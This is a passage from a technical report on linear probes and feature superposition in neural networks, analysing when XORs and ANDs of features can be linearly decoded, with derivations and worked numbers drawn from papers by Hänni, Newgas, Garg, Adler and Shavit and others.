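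Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017), in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, calculated how much that variation reduces capacity. If each of P points in d dimensions spreads without limit along D directions of its own, a probe can give a whole cloud one label only if its weight vector is perpendicular to all D of the cloud's directions. Meeting this condition for all P clouds leaves d − PD dimensions in which to separate the centers, and the capacity falls from 2 points per dimension to 2/(1 + 2D) clouds per dimension. In 4,096 dimensions, it falls from 8,192 points to about 81 clouds if each cloud has 50 directions.

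Clouds of finite size lie between these extremes. In the theory of Chung and colleagues, a D-dimensional cloud stops behaving like a point, and capacity drops toward the lower value, when the cloud's radius relative to its distance from the origin is on the order of 1/√D. High-dimensional clouds must therefore be quite compact to count as points.

With eight conditions, there are still enough dimensions. If each cloud varied along 500 directions of its own, the clouds would use 4,000 of the 4,096 dimensions, and the remaining 96 would be more than enough for eight centers. Directions that all the clouds share, such as text length, count only once. So dimension counting can explain why arbitrary dichotomies of eight conditions are decodable on new texts, but only if we also assume that the centers are affinely independent in the remaining directions.

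A milder kind of variation also lowers capacity. Rotondo and colleagues counted the ways to label pairs of points when both points in a pair must get the same label. The capacity is 2 pairs per dimension when the two points coincide, about 1.55 when the cosine of the angle between them is 0.9, and 1 when they are at right angles. Their simulations with random pairs agreed closely with the formula even in five dimensions.

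Noise in estimated averages can also make a labeling look decodable when it isn't. Suppose the true averages of four conditions form a flat square, and a researcher estimates each from 300 texts in 5,120 dimensions, with noise of standard deviation 1 in every coordinate. The noise will move the estimates out of the flat arrangement by a vector of length about 8, which makes the XOR of the four estimated averages separable. New texts would give a vector of about the same length in an unrelated direction. Its component along the old direction would typically be only about 0.1, with a random sign, so a probe fitted to the old averages would be useless on the new ones. Training and test averages therefore need to come from different inputs.

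### Sparse inputs

General position is a natural assumption for random points but a poor one for structured data. In *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) redo Cover's count for several kinds of structured data, including sparse data, where every input is a combination of at most s vectors from a larger collection. If the vectors are features, s is the largest number active at once.

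Inputs that share the same s active features all lie in one s-dimensional subspace. If N such inputs are in general position within that subspace, probes through the origin can separate exactly C(N, s) labelings, however wide the layer is. For 20 such inputs with five active features, that is C(20, 5) = 10,072 of the 1,048,576 possible labelings, or about 1%. Adding a threshold to the probe raises this only to about 3%. Twenty points in general position in 4,096 dimensions would allow every labeling.

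This case requires features that vary in strength. If features were strictly present or absent, inputs with the same active features would have the same activation, and no probe could tell them apart. Features in real networks may well vary in strength, but the result does not carry over directly to the binary model used here.

When inputs have different active features, the count depends on how many fall in each subspace and on how the subspaces overlap. In a small example from the proof, four vectors span three dimensions, and the fourth is the sum of the first two. They could be the activations for feature 1 alone, feature 2 alone, feature 3 alone, and features 1 and 2 together. Without a threshold, four vectors in general position would allow 14 labelings, but these four allow 12. In every lost labeling, features 1 and 2 have the same label when each occurs alone and the opposite label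 when they occur together.

The capacity also changes, from twice the number of dimensions to 2s. This capacity is guaranteed for almost every set of inputs, including sets that lie entirely within one subspace, so a varied set can have a much higher capacity. Häberle and Bölcskei also prove that the number of separable labelings never falls as s grows. Their results extend to collections with more vectors than dimensions, as in superposition, although the number then depends on the particular vectors. Sparsity lets a layer hold many features, but in this theory it tends to reduce the number of labelings a probe can separate.

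### How many XORs can fit

The number of separable labelings does not determine which labelings can be separable together. For example, m binary features have 2ᵐ possible inputs and 2ᵐ subsets. Each subset has an XOR, which is true when an odd number of its members are present. With 25 features, there are about 34 million XORs. Cover's formula allows far more separable labelings than that in 4,096 dimensions, but these XORs cannot all be separable there at once.

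The proof uses a table of +1s and −1s with a row for each XOR and a column for each input. The table's sign rank is the smallest number of dimensions in which the inputs can be placed so that a probe through the origin can reproduce each row. *Lower Bounds for Approximate Sign Rank* (Bindua, Hatami and colleagues, 2026) restates Forster's 2002 theorem that this sign rank is at least 2^(m/2), where m is the number of features. Giving the probe a threshold lowers the required number of dimensions by at most one. A layer with 4,096 dimensions can therefore make every XOR separable for at most 24 features, since 2¹² = 4,096. The limit is still 24 for LLaMA-2-13B, which has 5,120 dimensions, and 40 features would need about a million.

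The true limit may be lower, because Forster's bound is not exact. For two features it gives 2, but the sign rank is 3. A plane with a threshold is enough, as the layout with a point inside the triangle shows. For three features the bound gives 3, but *Sharp Logarithmic-Product Bounds for List Replicability of Sign Matrices* (2026) shows that the sign rank is 5. *Sign rank versus VC dimension* (2015) describes how to combine small tables into larger ones, which gives an upper bound on the sign rank. For the XORs of m features, 3^(m/2) dimensions are enough when m is even. Since 3⁷ = 2,187, all the XORs of 14 features fit in 4,096 dimensions, and the maximum number of features is between 14 and 24.

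Marks's results are compatible with this limit because he tested XORs of only two properties at a time. The pairwise XORs of m features need at most one dimension each, plus one for each feature, so the number of dimensions needed grows with the square of m rather than exponentially. Forster's theorem rules out the much stronger claim that a model with hundreds of freely combining features makes the XOR of every subset readable.

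Even that claim is less extreme if probes can make mistakes. Bindua and colleagues allow each probe a small fixed error rate, however often each input occurs. The number of dimensions needed then grows much more slowly than 2^(m/2), though still at least in proportion to m. Their construction uses one coordinate for the AND of each small set of features and approximates the XORs from those ANDs. The bounds contain unspecified constants, so we can't use them to calculate the number of features for 4,096 dimensions.

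Forster's theorem also assumes that every combination of features occurs. Sparse inputs rule out most combinations, which can remove the need for exponentially many dimensions. If there are 100 features and at most two are ever active together, a layer with one coordinate for each feature and one for the AND of each pair has 5,050 coordinates. For any subset of the features, a linear probe can start at 1, subtract 2 for each active feature in the subset, and add 4 for each pair in the subset whose features are both active. The score is −1 if exactly one feature in the subset is active and +1 if none or two are. All 2¹⁰⁰ XORs are therefore separable in slightly fewer dimensions than LLaMA-2-13B has, provided that the ANDs have already been computed.

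## Linear packing adds no decodable labelings

A few lines of algebra show that if a probe on the packed activation x = Φb can separate a labeling, some probe on the unpacked list b can separate it too. Packing alone therefore can't explain Marks's result. Derivations and numerical examples below without a named source are original to this report.

### Every probe on the activation is a probe on the features

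A probe computes the score w·x + c. Replacing x with the sum of the active feature vectors gives

w·x + c = v₁b₁ + v₂b₂ + … + vₙbₙ + c, where vᵢ = w·φᵢ.

The right-hand side is a linear probe on b, with one weight for each feature. If a probe on x separates a labeling, the probe on b with weights v₁ to vₙ gives the same output on every input, so it separates the labeling too. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) write the same sum for a probe that targets a single feature. The terms from all the other features are the interference.

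Not every probe on b has an equivalent probe on x. A probe on b can have any n weights, but a probe on x has only d weights, and these determine all n of the vᵢ. If a layer packs 100,000 features into 4,096 dimensions, no probe on x can produce most sets of feature weights. Probes on x can produce every set only if the feature vectors are linearly independent, which requires n to be no larger than d. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) points out that separable labelings stay separable in that case. Packing can therefore preserve or shrink the set of decodable labelings, but cannot enlarge it.

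The algebra doesn't require the features to be binary or sparse, or the overlaps to be small. Shi and colleagues also add a residual to the packed sum to represent noise or structure that the model of the activation leaves out. If the residual is independent of the features, each value of the residual only shifts the threshold of the probe on b, so the average accuracy cannot exceed that of the best probe on b. A residual that depends on the features could encode an XOR of them, but then the activation is no longer just a packed sum.

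Interference can sometimes help a probe. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which tend to occur together and may have similar directions, so each strengthens the readout of the other. This makes features that are already represented easier to read, but it does not make any new labeling decodable.

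### Interference contains no products

Even thousands of small overlaps cannot add up to an XOR, because each interference term is a constant times a single feature. A XOR B equals A + B − 2AB, and no term in the packed sum contains the product AB.

To see what this means for a probe, hold all the other features fixed and let r be their total contribution to the score, including c. The scores for the four combinations of A and B are

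- neither: s₀₀ = r
- A only: s₁₀ = r + v_A
- B only: s₀₁ = r + v_B
- both: s₁₁ = r + v_A + v_B

Therefore, s₀₀ + s₁₁ = s₁₀ + s₀₁. As in the flat square, a probe for the XOR would need one side of this equation to be positive and the other negative.

For example, if r = −0.4, v_A = 1 and v_B = 0.9, the scores are −0.4, 0.6, 0.5 and 1.5. The probe is right on the first three combinations and wrong on the last. Interference from a different set of active features shifts all four scores by the same amount. It might lower each by 0.2, but it cannot push 1.5 below zero and leave 0.5 above it.

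### The 75% ceiling

The identity implies that the 75% baseline for XOR is also the probe's maximum accuracy, however many other features share the layer. For any one setting of the other features, the probe gets at most three of the four combinations right. If the four are equally common in that setting, its accuracy there is at most 75%, and so is its average over all settings. This maximum therefore requires that the four combinations be equally common and that the other features be independent of which combination occurs.

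If the combinations are not equally common, the ceiling is 100% minus the frequency of the rarest one. Superposition relies on features being rare, so in ordinary text the ceiling can be very high. If A and B each occur independently in 5% of texts, they occur together in 0.25%, so a probe for A OR B scores 99.75% on the XOR.

The independence condition matters just as much. Suppose the list b also contains a feature g that is present in 90% of the inputs where both A and B hold and in 10% of the others. The score A + B − 2g − 0.5 then has the correct sign on 92.5% of a balanced set of inputs. The improvement comes from g, which improves a probe on the unpacked list just as much.

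### Conjunctions are nearly free

A linear probe can decode A AND B by adding the readings of the two features and applying a threshold of 1.5, as in the flat square. In a packed activation x, the readings are φ_A·x and φ_B·x, and their sum includes the interference in both readings.

In 4,096 dimensions with random feature directions and 40 other active features, that interference has a standard deviation of about 0.14. The threshold is 0.5 away from each of the sums it separates, 1 and 2. That is more than 3.5 standard deviations, so the probe will misclassify only about 1 in 6,000 of the inputs that contain A, B or both. With 400 other active features, the standard deviation rises to 0.44 and the probe misclassifies about one such input in eight. A wider layer would reduce this error, but it would not change the ceiling for XOR.

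Conjunctions are this easy to decode only if the readings are close to 0 or 1. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) calls a feature ε-linearly represented if some weighted sum of the activation, plus a constant, is within ε of the feature's value on every input. If A and B are both represented this way with ε below 1/4, then A AND B is true exactly when the sum of their readings exceeds 1.5.

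Two properties can each be linearly separable even when their conjunction is not. In the discussion of Marks's post, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, one reader gave an example with two coordinates that each range from 0 to 1. A holds when the first exceeds 0.5, and B when the second does. A linear probe can decode either property perfectly, but no line separates the points where both hold from the rest. Only one property holds at (1, 0.4) and at (0.4, 1), but both hold at their midpoint, (0.7, 0.7), and any line with the first two points on one side has the midpoint on that side too.

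### Packing can remove labelings

If at most one of three features is present at a time, there are four possible inputs: feature 1, feature 2, feature 3 and none. In the unpacked list, these are the points (1,0,0), (0,1,0), (0,0,1) and (0,0,0). The four points do not lie in one plane, so a linear probe can produce all 16 labelings.

Packing the features into a plane as three unit vectors at 120° to one another puts the inputs with one feature at the corners of an equilateral triangle and "none" at its center. The center is the average of the corners, so no line can separate "none" from the rest. That rules out two labelings, "some feature is present" and its negation, and leaves 14.

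On the unpacked list, "some feature is present" is one of the easiest labelings to decode, because a probe only has to add three numbers. In the plane, the three feature vectors sum to zero, so the three weights vᵢ of any probe also sum to zero and cannot all be positive.

Packing preserves the information, because the activation has length 1 if a feature is present and 0 if none is. Shi and colleagues show that a simple nonlinear decoder, which takes the dot product with each feature vector and replaces negative results with zero, recovers the features without error when only one is active. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* defines a feature as being in linear superposition if a linear decoder can reconstruct it to a set accuracy, and in non-linear superposition if only a nonlinear decoder can.

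Packing rules out more labelings if two of the three features can be present at once. There are then seven possible inputs, with 128 labelings. Before packing, the inputs are seven corners of a cube, and a probe can separate 72 of the labelings. Packing turns them into a regular hexagon with "none" at the center, and only 38 of the 72 remain separable. A probe can no longer separate "two features are present", but it can still decode each individual feature, since feature 1 is present whenever φ₁·x exceeds 1/4.

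### What linear access costs

In larger systems, whether probes can read even the individual features depends on the layer's width. Elhage and colleagues wrote that representing features as directions makes them "linearly accessible" to the next layer. Garg and colleagues treat representation and accessibility as separate claims. Linear representation means that the activation is a sum of feature vectors. Linear accessibility means that every feature has a probe vector whose dot product with the activation is within ε of the feature's value on every input with at most s active features.

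A classical result from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse lists from few measurements, is that a nonlinear decoder needs only on the order of s log(n/s) dimensions to recover n features when s of them are active. The decoder considers every list that would produce the observed activation and picks the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values. For linear probes, Garg and colleagues prove that on the order of s² log n dimensions are enough and that nearly as many, at least on the order of (s²/log s) log(n/s), are necessary. The number of dimensions needed therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of active features for linear probes, but roughly in proportion to that number for nonlinear decoders.

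The proof that s² log n dimensions are enough uses random feature vectors and probes each feature along its own vector. If every overlap is smaller than ε/s, s active features together cause an error smaller than ε. Overlaps that small require a number of dimensions proportional to (s/ε)² log n.

The lower bound is harder to prove, because a probe vector need not point in the same direction as its feature's vector. For example, with φ₁ = (1, 0) and φ₂ = (0.6, 0.8), the probe (1, −0.75) reads feature 1 with no interference from feature 2, even though the two feature vectors overlap. Each probe vector must have only a small overlap with the other features' vectors. Garg and colleagues put these overlaps in a table with one row per probe and one column per feature. The table's rank, which is the number of linearly independent rows, cannot exceed d. Noga Alon proved that a table with ones on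 the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have high rank. If d is too small, every large enough group of features must therefore contain a pair that interferes by more than ε/s. By a counting argument, some probe then has 2s such interfering features. At least s of these interfere with the same sign, so an input that activates those s features causes an error larger than ε.

The lower bound also applies when the features are binary and the probes only have to classify them as present or absent. It still applies if each probe has an added constant and an increasing activation function.

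Barin-Pacela and colleagues evaluate the formulas for a million features with 100 active. Nonlinear recovery takes about 920 dimensions and linear access about 20,000, so a layer with 4,096 dimensions is wide enough for nonlinear recovery but not for linear access. These figures are only illustrative because the unknown constants are assumed to be 1. The random construction of Garg and colleagues has explicit constants. With a million features and an allowed error of 1/2, it needs about 5,500 dimensions for five active features. For 100 active features it needs about 2.2 million, more than the million needed to give each feature its own dimension.

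Those guarantees cover the worst possible input. For a given set of s active features and random feature directions, Vompa finds that on the order of s log n dimensions are enough for all the readings to be accurate with high probability. With 100 active features among a million, an allowed error of 1/2 and no noise, the formula gives about 15,000 dimensions for a 99% chance of success. Ivanitskiy and colleagues find a similar gap for binary features read through a ReLU. Up to the order of d/log n features can be active on random inputs, but only about √d in the worst case, even with very evenly spread feature vectors.

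A researcher who trains one probe at a time may not notice the problem. In 4,096 dimensions with random directions and 100 active features, interference on an absent feature has a standard deviation of about 0.16. A threshold of 0.5 then gives a false alarm on about 0.07% of inputs, so the probe looks nearly perfect. But probes for all million features would together give about 700 false alarms per input, when only 100 features are present.

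These results show that packing makes features already on the list harder to read linearly. A nonlinear decoder that recovers b could then compute any XOR of its entries, so the packed activation contains the information an XOR requires. A linear probe cannot compute the XOR from those entries.

### What could escape the argument

The 75% ceiling assumes that the activation is a sum of feature vectors, that none of those features is tied to the combination of A and B, and that accuracy is measured over the whole population of inputs. Marks's probes scored far above 75% on balanced data, so at least one of these assumptions fails for LLaMA-2-13B.

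Finite samples are the least likely explanation. Marks tested the probes on new texts, so only sampling error could push their measured accuracy above the ceiling. His first test set had 600 texts, which gives a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points at 75% accuracy, far too small to explain accuracy of nearly 100%.

Alternatively, the list may contain features that depend on the label. Marks's example was a model with a feature for "is Michael Jordan", the conjunction of a first name and a last name. A probe that can read both names and this third feature can compute the XOR of the names. No single feature obviously represents the conjunction of "Alice" and "not", but many features might each be weakly related to it. Suppose each is present in 55% of the texts where both properties hold and in 45% of the others, and the features are otherwise independent. Even with perfect readings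 of "Alice" and "not", a probe would need more than 2,000 of these features to reach 99% accuracy. Marks leaned towards this explanation, but he saw no evident reason why so many features should be related to an arbitrary conjunction.

Superposition could help indirectly. The no-gain result compares x with the same feature list b, but a network without superposition would have a shorter list, with at most d features. Packing makes room for thousands more, and some of them may be related to the conjunction. An earlier layer must still have computed those features, and if they respond to A and B together beyond their separate effects, that computation was nonlinear.

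The remaining way to make additional labelings decodable is nonlinear computation on the packed features. If a layer's output contains products of features, s₀₀ + s₁₁ need not equal s₁₀ + s₀₁, and a probe can use the difference. For instance, a single ReLU neuron that receives A + B − 1 outputs 1 when both properties hold and 0 otherwise. This output is the product AB, which the packed sum lacks.

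## Nonlinear layers make ANDs and XORs readable

If a layer outputs the product AB as well as A and B, a linear probe can compute every Boolean function of the two properties. XOR is A + B − 2AB. In general, let f₀₀, f₁₀, f₀₁ and f₁₁ be the values that a function should take on the four combinations. The weighted sum

f₀₀ + (f₁₀ − f₀₀)A + (f₀₁ − f₀₀)B + (f₁₁ − f₁₀ − f₀₁ + f₀₀)AB

matches all four, and there are 16 ways to choose them. To explain decodable XORs by computation in superposition, one therefore has to explain how a layer can supply AB for a very large number of pairs at once.

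The product must also be fairly accurate. If the readings of A, B and AB are each off by up to ε, the XOR can be off by 4ε, so a threshold of 1/2 is safe only when ε is below 1/8. The weighted sum (A + B)/2 − 1/4 equals −1/4, 1/4 or 3/4, which is within 1/4 of AB on every input, but substituting it for AB in the XOR formula gives 1/2 whether the XOR is 0 or 1.

### The universal-AND task

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, by Kaarel Hänni, Jake Mendel, Dmitry Vaintrob and Lawrence Chan, turns this into a task called universal AND. The input is m binary features, of which at most s are active. A single ReLU layer has to ε-linearly represent the AND of every pair, meaning that a linear readout can recover each AND to within ε. One neuron per pair, each computing ReLU(A + B − 1), would solve the task exactly, so the question is how few neurons are enough.

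This standard is stricter than linear separability because later layers have to use the results. If A and B are each readable to within ε, a neuron that receives the sum of the readings minus 1 outputs A AND B to within 2ε, since a ReLU never enlarges the difference between two inputs. Features that are merely separable may have no margin. Hänni and colleagues use the earlier example of two continuous coordinates with both thresholds at zero, where a tiny change in a coordinate can switch the AND from 0 to 1. A ReLU layer's output changes continuously with its input, so no such layer can represent this AND with an error below 1/2.

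They incorrectly state a stronger result, which Shi and colleagues repeat, that no ReLU layer can make this AND linearly separable. A ReLU layer can do so, although it cannot add a margin. The smaller of the two coordinates is positive exactly when both are, and it equals (x₁ + x₂ − |x₁ − x₂|)/2, which a readout can compute from six ReLU neurons.

If an AND only has to be separable, it needs no nonlinear layer, because a probe can add the two features' readings and apply a threshold. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Ball and the Box* how wide a packed activation must be for such thresholds to get every pairwise AND right at once, with high probability. For 100,000 features with random directions and 40 active, the finite-size version of their formulas gives about 6,200 dimensions with a threshold of 1.5, and about 4,100 with the best threshold. A probe can use these thresholded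 ANDs to read the XOR only if the network itself applies the thresholds and passes on the results.

### Sharing neurons between pairs

Hänni and colleagues need fewer neurons because they use each one for many pairs of features. Every neuron receives a random subset of the features, each with weight 1, and has a bias of −1. It therefore outputs the number of active features in its subset minus one, or 0 if none are active. The readout for A AND B averages all the neurons whose subsets contain both A and B.

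Suppose there are 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, and each feature has a 5% chance of being in any given neuron's subset. Each feature then reaches about 500 neurons, and each pair of features shares about 25. Let A, B and C be the only active features.

- **A AND B:** the shared neurons output 1, or 2 if C is also in the subset. The average reading is about 1.05, and the correct value is 1.
- **A AND D, where D is absent:** a shared neuron outputs 0 unless B or C is also in its subset. The average reading is about 0.10 instead of 0.
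- **D AND E, both absent:** an error requires at least two of the three active features to be in the same subset. The average reading is below 0.01.

In this way, 10,000 neurons can do what would otherwise take 499,500. The method relies on sparsity because with 40 active features, the reading for A AND D would average almost 2.

Those figures are averages, and some pairs will do worse. For a fixed s, a guarantee covering every pair and every input requires a width on the order of log⁸ m/ε². This grows far more slowly than the number of pairs, but if the unknown constant is 1 and ε is 1/8, the formula gives more than one neuron per pair until there are roughly 300,000 features. Hänni's group acknowledged that it had designed the constructions for the large-m limit and could not promise good performance at realistic sizes.

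### Packed inputs

So far each feature has had its own input. If the features are instead packed into fewer dimensions, as x = Φb, a neuron must add up the readings φᵢ·x for its whole subset, and every absent feature contributes some interference. Suppose 100,000 features share 10,000 dimensions along random directions, with three active. If each subset includes 5% of the features, it contains 5,000. The reading of an absent feature is typically off by about 0.017, and 5,000 such errors with random signs add up to about 1.2, which is too much for a neuron whose correct output is usually 0 or 1.

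For random feature vectors, this limits the number of features to roughly d^1.5, ignoring logarithms. So m packed features need about m^(2/3) neurons, the figure in the paper's abstract. The theorem on packed inputs gives a smaller figure, about √m, but requires only that some suitable set of feature vectors exists.

If a designer can choose the vectors freely, packing need not carry a penalty. Each feature can have a vector with a 1 for every neuron it should reach and a 0 elsewhere. The activation then already contains each neuron's sum, so the layer only has to subtract 1 and apply the ReLU. In the example above, two such vectors are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.05. The penalty for packing therefore depends on how well the earlier layer's encoding suits the next layer.

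The products come from the ReLU. The layer works at least as well when its inputs are not in superposition, so superposition in the input does not explain why the ANDs are readable. Superposition helps by letting the products share neurons, so a small layer can compute many of them.

### Random weights can be enough

Hänni and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3 that random weights suffice. They draw a ReLU layer's weights from a normal distribution and set its biases to zero. For unpacked inputs with a fixed s, the layer almost certainly ε-linearly represents every pairwise AND once it has on the order of 1/ε² neurons, up to logarithmic factors.

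The readout for A AND B adds the outputs of neurons whose weights for A and B have the same sign and subtracts the outputs of neurons whose weights have opposite signs. When only A is present, the weight for B has no effect, so the two groups have the same average output and cancel. When both are present, the weights reinforce each other in the same-sign neurons and partly cancel in the others. If the weights have a standard deviation of 1 and no other feature is active, the same-sign neurons average 0.80 and the opposite-sign neurons 0.33. Without the ReLU, both groups would average zero because positive and negative sums would be equally common.

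Other active features weaken this signal by adding noise to each neuron's input. With s active features, the difference between the two groups shrinks as 1/√s while the noise grows as √s. For larger s, the reading has a standard error of roughly 3s/√d. With 10,000 neurons, that is about 0.3 for ten active features and 1.2 for 40. A more general version of the theorem, for packed inputs, gives √(s/d) instead of s/√d, but its proof appears to omit a division by the shrinking signal. That version also assumes that all inputs have nearly the same length, because the correct scale for the readout depends on s. Without that assumption, the construction needs three layers instead of one.

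The theorem implies that a probe can find a function of the features that the network never learned and does not use. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this "could explain the findings of Marks". But Marks's network with shuffled weights should then have had readable XORs too, and his probes found none. The dependence on s may be part of the reason. With 100 independent features active, this readout would need about eight million neurons to reduce the standard error to 0.1. The theorem shows that random layers can produce readable ANDs when inputs are very sparse, but it's unclear whether a language model's representations of text are sparse enough.

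### A trained universal-AND circuit

Newgas trained a network with 1,000 neurons on universal AND, with three of 100 unpacked inputs active in each example. Any given pair of inputs was active together in only 0.06% of examples, so the network could have scored well by always answering 0. To prevent this, Newgas weighted the loss so that pairs with neither, one or both inputs active counted equally overall.

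After training, each neuron's input weights took only two values. Typical values were 0.1, with a probability of 0.75, and −0.25. For any two inputs v₁ and v₂, the neurons therefore fall into four classes:

- Class A has a weight of 0.1 on both inputs (about 562 of the 1,000 neurons).
- Class B1 has 0.1 on v₁ and −0.25 on v₂ (about 188).
- Class B2 has −0.25 on v₁ and 0.1 on v₂ (about 188).
- Class C has −0.25 on both (about 62, although the paper's formula for its share would give 188).

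With a bias of 0.05, and ignoring the other inputs, the outputs are as follows.

| v₁ | v₂ | Class A | Class B1 | Class B2 | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros are where the ReLU has removed a negative value. Let A, B1, B2 and C now stand for the average output of each class. The readouts are

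AND = 4(A + C − B1 − B2)

XOR = (20/3)(B1 + B2 − 2C).

When only v₁ is active, the AND readout is 4 × (0.15 + 0 − 0.15 − 0) = 0, and the XOR readout is (20/3) × 0.15 = 1. When both are active, AND is 4 × 0.25 = 1 and XOR is 0. The four columns of the table are linearly independent, so a weighted sum of them can produce any of the 16 functions.

The formula that Newgas prints for reading v₁ alone, 4A − 4B1 + (8/3)B2 − (8/3)C, actually recovers v₂. In the second row, where v₁ is 0 and v₂ is 1, it gives 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. Swapping the weights of B1 and B2 corrects it:

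v₁ = 4A + (8/3)B1 − 4B2 − (8/3)C.

The slip doesn't affect the comparison of weight sizes, because only the order of the weights changes. They total 13.3 for v₁, 16 for AND and 26.7 for XOR. The difference grows when the weights are spread over individual neurons, because half of the XOR weight falls on class C, the smallest class. The XOR weight vector is about 3.5 times as long as the one for v₁ and 2.7 times as long as the one for AND, so independent noise in the neurons would disturb the XOR reading more than the other two by the same factors.

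### How the error grows

The other active inputs add noise, each contributing 0.1 or −0.25 to a neuron's input. With s = 3, Newgas's formula gives this noise a standard deviation of about 0.26, which is larger than any entry in the table. A single neuron is therefore nearly useless, so the readout averages over hundreds of them.

Newgas estimates that the variance of the reading is of order s²/d. One factor of s comes from the noise, which grows with the number of active inputs. The other comes from the larger weights the readout needs because noise makes the four classes harder to tell apart. The derivation is approximate, but the result agrees with the s/√d error for random weights.

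With 1,000 neurons, s²/d is 0.009 for three active inputs and 2.5 for 50. Using the typical weights, and assuming that the ReLU keeps about a third of the noise variance, the standard error of the AND reading is about 0.18 with three active inputs and 3 with 50, which is too large to distinguish 0 from 1. Matching the accuracy for three active inputs with 50 would take about 278,000 neurons, or 56 for every pair.

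The training results show a similar limit. Newgas found that networks tended to learn cruder solutions once about ten inputs were active, particularly when they had no more neurons than inputs. Some networks output 0.4(vᵢ + vⱼ), which contains no product. In others, the first layer stayed at its initial values and only the readout changed.

Newgas and Hänni's group also tested networks with a frozen, random first layer. In Newgas's runs, the loss was higher with random weights than with the two-valued ones, but only by a constant factor. For both universal AND and the corresponding XOR task, Hänni's group trained a narrow network normally, then gave its first layer new random weights, froze it and trained only the readout. The errors were comparably small before and after. The group called this weak evidence because they had no clear standard for how small an error counts as success. Still,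 both experiments suggest that a pair's XOR can be readable without the first layer learning anything about that pair, provided that the inputs are sparse and the layer is wide enough.

### Can a probe read any Boolean circuit?

Newgas interprets these results more broadly, suggesting that a linear readout can recover any Boolean circuit of sparse binary features, with some error, if the features are stored in superposition along sufficiently random directions. Storage alone does not allow this, because the stored vector is a weighted sum of the features and contains no products of them. The frozen layer in the experiment applied a ReLU after a random embedding, and the recovery depended on that ReLU.

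If we remove the ReLU from the four classes, A + C and B1 + B2 both equal −0.15(v₁ + v₂) + 0.1. Their difference is then 0 on every input, and so is the AND readout. The XOR readout becomes a multiple of v₁ + v₂, which is largest when both inputs are active, where XOR should be 0. The statement is reasonable if it refers to activations after a nonlinearity.

"Any Boolean circuit" also needs a limit on size. Functions of three inputs require eight classes of neurons, and with the same weights the smallest class would contain only about 16 of the 1,000 neurons. XORs of many features are especially sensitive to errors. An XOR of n features is a weighted sum of the ANDs of every subset of those features, counting single features as ANDs. The absolute weights add up to (3ⁿ − 1)/2, which is 4 for two features, 13 for three and 29,524 for ten. If each AND is off by up to 0.01, the XOR of two features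 is off by at most 0.04, but the XOR of ten could be off by almost 300. Hänni and colleagues prove that a single layer can represent the outputs of sparse circuits of a fixed, small depth, but the width their method requires grows exponentially with depth.

### Systematic interference

The estimates above treat interference as random noise. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, objected that it is systematic. The feature vectors could have been drawn differently, but a network has one set of weights, so the same group of active features produces the same interference every time.

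Errors with random signs partly cancel, while errors with the same sign add up. Suppose a neuron in a layer of width d receives interference of about 1/√d from each of N absent features. If the signs are random, the total is about √(N/d), so the neuron can tolerate on the order of d absent features before it misfires. If the signs are all the same, the total is about N/√d and the limit falls to about √d. For d = 4,096, the limits are roughly 4,096 and 64 features.

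Bushnaq pointed out that errors with the same sign are likely when one layer feeds another. ReLU outputs are never negative, so features computed by a ReLU layer tend to have vectors that overlap positively. After discussing this with Mendel, Bushnaq concluded that adjusting the biases would help, but that two ANDs that share a feature, such as A AND B and A AND C, would still overlap positively.

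The later paper by Hänni and colleagues adds error-correction layers between the computing layers. Each feature gets a small random set of neurons with random positive and negative signs, and the layer rounds each neuron's value to the nearest whole number. They argue that with these layers, a network of width d can emulate sparse circuits of width about d^1.5 through many steps. But the guarantee excludes a negligible fraction of inputs, and Bushnaq worried that the inputs that matter for a network might be unusual ones.

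The objection is weaker against probes. A researcher trains a probe after the network's weights are fixed, so the probe can cancel consistent interference or even use it as a signal. Hoagy's proposal requires the interference to be systematic. Bushnaq's argument mainly concerns whether the network itself can keep computing with thousands of packed ANDs.

### How many functions a network can compute

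The limit on what the network itself can compute is firmer. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove the bound mentioned earlier, that a network of width d can compute only on the order of d²/log d features in superposition. The bound applies, for example, to computing a chosen list of m′ pairwise ANDs when both the inputs and the outputs are in superposition.

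A network with a fixed architecture needs different parameters for each list of ANDs it might compute, so its parameters must contain enough bits to specify the list. With 100,000 features there are about 5 billion pairs, and picking one takes about 32 bits, so a list of a million ANDs takes about 32 million bits. At 8 bits per parameter, that is 4 million parameters, or one square weight matrix for a layer of about 2,000 neurons. Adler and Shavit prove that this lower bound on parameters holds, up to constants, even if the network makes some errors. They also construct a network that computes a list of m′ ANDs exactly with on the order of √m′ log m′ neurons, for inputs with a constant number of active features.

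This bound doesn't apply to universal AND, as Adler and Shavit note for an earlier version of the construction. The task always includes every pair, so the layer's weights don't have to encode which pairs to compute. The information about which neurons to use for each pair is in the readout weights, of which Newgas's network has 1,000 per output. Probing works the same way, since the researcher picks the pair and fits the weights. Probes may therefore be able to read far more XORs than the number of ANDs the network could select, compute and pass on in superposition.

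### Does training produce such computation?

In 2025, Dan Braun and colleagues trained a toy network that seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons. It had 50 ReLU neurons and had to output the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. Its loss was lower than that of a network that computes 50 of the outputs perfectly and ignores the rest.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced this advantage to a side effect of the design. The network received its inputs along random, slightly overlapping directions, and a connection carried them past the neurons to the output. This mixed the inputs, in effect adding a linear term to the task. The advantage grew with the size of that term, up to a point, and disappeared when they removed it. The neurons' weights were also concentrated in the 50 directions where the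 mixing was strongest. So the low loss was not good evidence that the network computed 100 nonlinear functions with 50 neurons.

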